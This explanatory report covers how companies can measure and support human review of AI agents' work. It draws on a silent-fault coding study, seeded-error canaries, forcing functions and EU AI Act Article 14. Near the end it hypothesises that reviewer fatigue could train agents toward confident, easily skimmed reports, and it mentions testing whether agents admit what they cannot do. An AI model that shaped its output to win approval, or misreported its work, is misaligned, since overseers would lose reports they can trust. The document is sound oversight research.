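*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked the agent's work. Behavioral oversight is what they visibly did to find evidence beyond the agent's first output, such as rereading the requirements or running a test. Effective oversight is whether they found the fault and fixed it. Surveying reviewers measures perceived oversight, and logging their clicks measures behavioral oversight. To measure effective oversight, a company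 needs work containing faults it already knows about.

### Silent faults in code

The researchers first interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Several had noticed only afterwards that they had stopped checking. One became careful again when the AI cited an article that didn't exist.

In the main experiment, 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with a silent fault for another, and code with a visible fault for the third, in varying order. The code with the silent fault passed the automatic checks that participants had to run before finishing. The visible fault made the checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question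 the agent.

Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent faults in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). The rise remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between tasks. But participants saw their results after the first round, and at least one then suspected a trap. Practice may also have helped.

People who missed a silent fault seldom suspected that they had. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was nearly the same whether they had fixed the fault or missed it, and seeing their first-round results didn't significantly change it. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were a better indicator of whether they had fixed the fault. The 16 people who fixed one silent fault and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough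 on the one they fixed. But they gave these ratings after finishing, and finding a fault might itself make someone feel thorough.

In 65 of the 71 tasks with silent faults, people did something beyond the required checks, so few of the 43 misses came from doing nothing extra. The published counts show where the misses occurred.

| What the person did | Misses |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
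| Made general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a specific problem, but not the one in the code | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault but didn't recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the fault but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

In one task, the agent's code added up a member's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not expose this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose it, because the balance should then be zero. To choose that test, a person has to think of refunds as a possible source of error. This is a good argument for giving reviewers specific questions about each run instead of asking them to look it over.

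People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent faults they caught and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. Some of the extra time probably went to repairs, so the difference doesn't prove that slower reading finds more faults. Beginners fixed 17% of silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Neither eye movements nor heart rate reliably distinguished the faults people caught from those they missed.

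People fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. A visible failure may therefore make people more careful for about one task, until a single success relaxes them again. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, and the evidence is weak. The 11 tasks came from only six people, and a test that allows for repeated measurements gave a p-value of 0.046, just under the usual limit of 0.05. The faults also varied in difficulty, with catch rates from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

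Two-thirds of the tasks in this experiment began with faulty code, compared with 1% of the invoice runs, and nobody lost money when a participant was wrong. The invoice company therefore can't assume the same catch rates. The confident misses are more worrying because participants had good reason to expect faults.

### What a company can measure without known faults

Mitchell and colleagues propose that companies monitor the quality of oversight as they would any other part of a system. Three of their measures can be calculated from a review screen's logs alone. The table adds an innocent explanation for each warning sign.

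| Measure | Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | It falls while approvals stay constant, or doesn't rise for more complex runs | The reviewer has learned where to look |
| Refusal rate | It falls as the session goes on | The agent made fewer mistakes |
| Requests for evidence | They don't increase when more is at stake | The screen already shows the evidence |

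Every sign has an innocent explanation, so these measures are better for deciding when to investigate than for judging a reviewer. They are also more informative when the company compares reviewers with their own past records. In the silent-fault study, people reported being more thorough on tasks that took them longer than usual, but people who were slower than others did not tend to report being more thorough.

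High agreement with a system is as ambiguous as a high approval rate. Police in Spain use software called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence. An outside audit found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a guidance paper from the EU's data protection supervisor. The rate could be that high because the software is accurate or because the officers are inattentive.

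A company that counts reviewers' requests for evidence should also look at what they asked for. In the silent-fault study, the largest group of misses followed general checks, which would pass for diligence in a simple count. For example, when an invoice has a new account number, opening the supplier's record is a relevant check, but scrolling through the whole trace may not be.

A more direct test is to compare how well the company does with and without review. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar, lists this comparison among possible measures, along with how long reviewers take to resolve a problem and whether they follow the agreed procedure.

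Suppose the invoice company's detector flags nine faulty runs a week and the reviewer catches seven. At $200 a fault, this saves $1,400. Reading 60 runs costs $600. If the reviewer also delays five good payments at a cost of $10 each, review is worth about $750 a week. The company can count the reviewer's hours and the delayed payments, but it can't see the two faults the reviewer missed. If it wrongly believes the reviewer catches everything, it will have no reason to improve the review.

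### Seeded errors

Mitchell and colleagues use the term "canaries" for seeded errors, which are known faults planted to test a reviewer. They suggest testing agents in a similar way, for example by asking an agent to summarize a deliberately deleted file and checking whether it admits that it can't.

Airports already do this with baggage screeners. In threat image projection, software inserts a realistic image of a threat, such as a weapon, into x-ray images at unpredictable moments. The screener responds as if the threat were real, and the software immediately shows whether they caught or missed it. This both measures detection and gives screeners practice. The European Union guidance recommends the method for people who oversee automated decisions and says it prevents complacency, but gives no detection rates. In 2025, Buser and colleagues examined how well the scores measure a screener's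 ability.

Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands also included a known fault in each session. Anthropic could not have calculated the testers' catch rate without one.

The calculation is less precise for a small company. Suppose the invoice company adds two seeded errors to the reviewer's queue each week, and after ten weeks the reviewer has caught 16 of 20. The catch rate is 80%, but 20 errors are a small sample. With $\hat p$ for the observed rate, n for the number of seeded errors, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the Wilson interval is

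$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For 16 of 20, this gives 58% to 92%. The interval narrows slowly as the company adds more errors.

| Seeded errors caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 38% to 96% |
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| 320 of 400 | 80% | 76% to 84% |

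The catch rate also gives an estimate of how many real faults the reviewer missed. If the reviewer found 72 real faults in the same ten weeks, and that was 80% of those in the queue, the queue contained 90 and the reviewer missed 18. Using the ends of the interval instead of 80% gives a range of about 6 to 51 missed faults.

This estimate is accurate only if the seeded errors are as hard to find as the real ones. Suppose that, of the 20 seeded errors, the reviewer caught all 10 altered account numbers but only six of the 10 overcharges. If four out of five real errors are overcharges, the true catch rate is about 68%, not 80%. The company should base its seeded errors on past incidents, keep the kinds in realistic proportions, and report the catch rate for each kind separately. The mix will still leave out incidents that nobody noticed.

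Seeded errors alone can make a reviewer look better than they are, because someone who refuses every run catches them all. The company also has to count refusals of good runs. Suppose a reviewer who caught 80% of faults and refused 5% of good runs now catches only 50% of faults. If they now refuse only 0.6% of good runs, their sensitivity (d′) is still about 2.5, and they have only become more reluctant to object. If they still refuse 5%, their sensitivity has dropped to about 1.6. Feedback about missed faults might correct the reluctance, while a drop in sensitivity suggests tiredness or a need for training.

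Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed canary could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. But one miss is a poor trigger, because even a reviewer who catches 80% of faults has a 67% chance of missing at least one in five. Three misses in a row are a clearer sign of a problem. The chance of missing all three is under 1% for that reviewer and 12.5% for one who catches only half.

If the company inserts a faulty invoice at the start of the process, it tests the detector and the reviewer together. A detector that flags 90% of faults and a reviewer who catches 80% of those flagged would together stop 72% of faults. If the company puts the invoice directly in the reviewer's queue, it tests only the reviewer. In either case, the payment system must block the seeded payment whatever the reviewer decides, and the software must keep the run out of the known-good baseline.

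The company can also use seeded errors to find out which of two review screens works better, by showing each error on a randomly chosen screen. Most studies of displays have been too small to answer this question. The company would need about 80 errors per screen to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 60% and 80%. At two errors a week in total, the test would take a year and a half. A larger company with many reviewers could finish in a month, and so could one that tests approval prompts, which take seconds to answer.

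Adding faults to the queue also makes reviewers miss a smaller share of them, because people catch faults more reliably when faults are more common. Adding two faults to a random sample of 60 runs would raise the average number of faults in the sample from 0.6 to 2.6. The measured catch rate may therefore be higher than the rate before testing began. This is welcome if the company keeps adding faults, but a short test could overstate how well reviewers do the rest of the year.

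### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing functions are features that make people think about a decision before they can complete it. One version requires the reviewer to record a judgment before seeing the AI's. This should reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, and it records how often the AI's answer changed the reviewer's mind. Other versions let the reviewer choose when to see the AI's answer, or prompt the reviewer to state what assumption an approval depends on.

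Mitchell and colleagues cite *To trust or to think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which found that forcing functions can reduce overreliance on AI, and which they say offers early evidence that people may like systems that reduce it less. Many Claude Code users already bypass its approval prompts, so a company can't count on a feature that annoys people if they can disable it.

Recording a judgment in advance doesn't always make people better at the task. In Kunar's experiment with mammograms, volunteers who answered before seeing the software's marks missed fewer masses, but their overall sensitivity was the same.

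The extra step also takes time. If it adds two minutes to each 15-minute reading, the invoice reviewer can read 53 runs a week instead of 60. If the skipped runs were as likely to be faulty as the others, a reviewer who caught 70% of faults would have to catch 79% to find as many as before. The skipped runs will normally be the least suspicious, so a smaller improvement may be enough. A company could also require the step only for new accounts and large amounts, where a wrong approval does the most damage.

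### Breaks, rotation and feedback

Of the ways to keep reviewers attentive, breaks have the longest research record. Half an hour of rest fully restored the performance of Mackworth's volunteers. *Rest is best* (Helton and Russell, 2015), which Mitchell and colleagues cite in favor of enforced breaks, compared rest with interruptions in monitoring tasks. The benefit for experts at work is less clear, since the readers in English breast screening showed no clear loss of detection that a break could reverse.

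Rotation moves reviewers between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and doing it without. If rest is better than an interruption, switching an exhausted reviewer from invoices to expense claims will probably help less than giving them a break. Working without AI is meant to preserve the skill that review depends on. Mitchell and colleagues cite an observational study of doctors performing colonoscopies that found a risk of lost skill after exposure to AI. A reviewer who never processes an invoice by hand may gradually forget what a suspicious one looks like. Processing a few each week would maintain that knowledge and give the company some carefully checked runs for its baseline.

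Feedback improved performance in the laboratory monitoring task described earlier. Participants in the silent-fault study also did better after seeing their results, but everyone received results, so the improvement could have come from practice. Their confidence also stayed high. Telling reviewers their overall score may therefore be less useful than showing them the faults they missed and the evidence that would have exposed them.

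The company can give reviewers immediate feedback on seeded errors because it already knows the right answers, whereas it may not learn that a real payment was fraudulent until the supplier complains weeks later. If a visible failure sharpens attention for only a task or two, as the silent-fault study hints, a batch of seeded errors on Monday morning won't do much for attention on Friday. Spreading them through the week at unpredictable times should work better, and would also keep reviewers from guessing when a test is coming.

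The European Union guidance adds a second reviewer for critical decisions, under what it calls the four-eyes principle. The second reviewer can check the first one's decision, or both can judge without seeing each other's answers. Judging separately makes it less likely that one reviewer's mistake will influence the other.

If two reviewers each catch 80% of faults and miss faults independently, together they catch 96%. But people tend to miss the same difficult faults. Suppose half of all faults are easy and everyone catches them, while each reviewer catches 60% of the other half. Each still catches 80% overall, but together they catch 92%. The second reading also takes 15 minutes that someone could spend on a run nobody has read, so a second reading makes most sense for payments that are both large and hard to recover.

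### Can better tools fix oversight?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that they can't do so alone. Their argument starts from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983. As a machine takes over more of the work, people get less practice and lose track of what is happening, so they are least prepared when the machine fails and they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer".

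Reviewer fatigue could also make agents worse. Developers often train and evaluate AI models on users' approvals. A tired reviewer may approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, and training on those approvals would reward the agent for producing more of it. Later reviewers would then have even less to hold their attention. This loop is a hypothesis, but a company could look for it by tracking whether an agent's reports become more confident or easier to skim when reviewers show signs of fatigue.

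The authors want AI developers to build interfaces that keep people engaged, and employers to provide breaks, training, and enough practice without AI. They answer three objections:

- Some people expect the effects on thinking to be modest and to fade as users adapt, as happened with search engines. The authors reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorize. They also point to users' own reports of declining attention, and argue that agents are changing faster than people can adapt.
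- Others consider oversight a problem of tools, which better explanations and logs will solve. The authors partly agree. But explanations can be wrong or can anchor the reader, and using them takes the same critical thinking that heavy use of AI weakens. No screen can make up for a nine-hour session or a reviewer who doesn't understand the work.
- The third objection is that alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, will make oversight unnecessary. The authors reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on people's preferences can't guarantee it when people prefer fluent, agreeable answers.

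The reply to the first objection is the weakest. Users' reports are poor evidence of performance, and the cited brain recordings come from people writing essays with AI, not reviewing its work. The mammogram readers worked for two hours without a clear drop in detection. The reply to the second objection has better support, because a review display that made people more confident in wrong answers didn't help them catch more errors.

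Another objection, which the three don't quite cover, is that handing some decisions to software could achieve more, with fewer resources, than helping people pay attention. In Anthropic's experiment, software stopped far more of the dangerous commands than people did. The argument for supporting reviewers is stronger when they have information the software lacks, such as whether a supplier really changed banks.

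### Surveillance and gamed measures

Measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. An employer could collect decision times to improve a screen and later use them to decide whom to dismiss. The measures are also subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it.

Reviewers can game each of these measures. If they have a minimum reading time, they can leave a trace open while answering email. If they have a target for refusals, they can refuse a few harmless invoices, and if they have a target for consulting evidence, they can open documents without reading them. Seeded errors are harder to game, but reviewers may learn to recognize them by a reused supplier name or an odd time of day. They will then score well on the test without catching more real faults.

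The company can reduce these risks by reporting results for the whole team, using them to compare screens and schedules, and keeping them out of pay and promotion decisions. Reviewers should know that some errors are seeded, but not which ones. The paper leaves open how best to balance these risks against the benefits.

Incentives affect review even if nobody measures how well it works. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers not benefit from approval, and that employers drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. The European Union guidance describes a study in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to be fair than from one that wasn't, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. If a manager complains about every late payment, an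 invoice reviewer has a reason to approve invoices, and highlights and checklists don't remove it.

### What European law asks for

The main legal duty in the EU comes from Article 14 of the AI Act, which applies to high-risk AI systems. These include certain listed uses, such as remote biometric identification, and AI in some regulated products. An agent that pays suppliers probably doesn't count as high-risk.

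According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight has to be in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate, the people responsible for it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected behavior
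- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

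None of these oversight duties applies yet. In July 2026, the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), whose recitals mention delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Article 14 now applies from December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* notes. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the requested standards for high-risk systems, covering quality management, had appeared by then.

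Once the rules apply, the provider must build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the organization using it. That organization must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't require seeded errors or any other particular test of reviewers. A company could therefore give its reviewers a stop button and a warning about automation bias without knowing whether they catch anything, although it might then struggle to show that its oversight is effective.

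The duty to enable people to remain aware of automation bias looks especially weak, because training and instructions haven't reliably prevented the bias in experiments. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce.

The 2025 guidance from the data protection supervisor is more practical, though it offers no legal interpretation. It recommends regular outside audits of how much people rely on a system's output, whether they have enough time, and whether they should judge a case before seeing the system's answer. It also recommends training people on examples of the system's failures, which reduced automation bias in research it cites. The European Union guidance advises investigating the alerts, procedures and workload before blaming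 a reviewer who misses something. If a reviewer at the invoice company missed a fraudulent payment, the company would first ask why it was the sixtieth run that person had read that week and whether the screen showed the altered account number.
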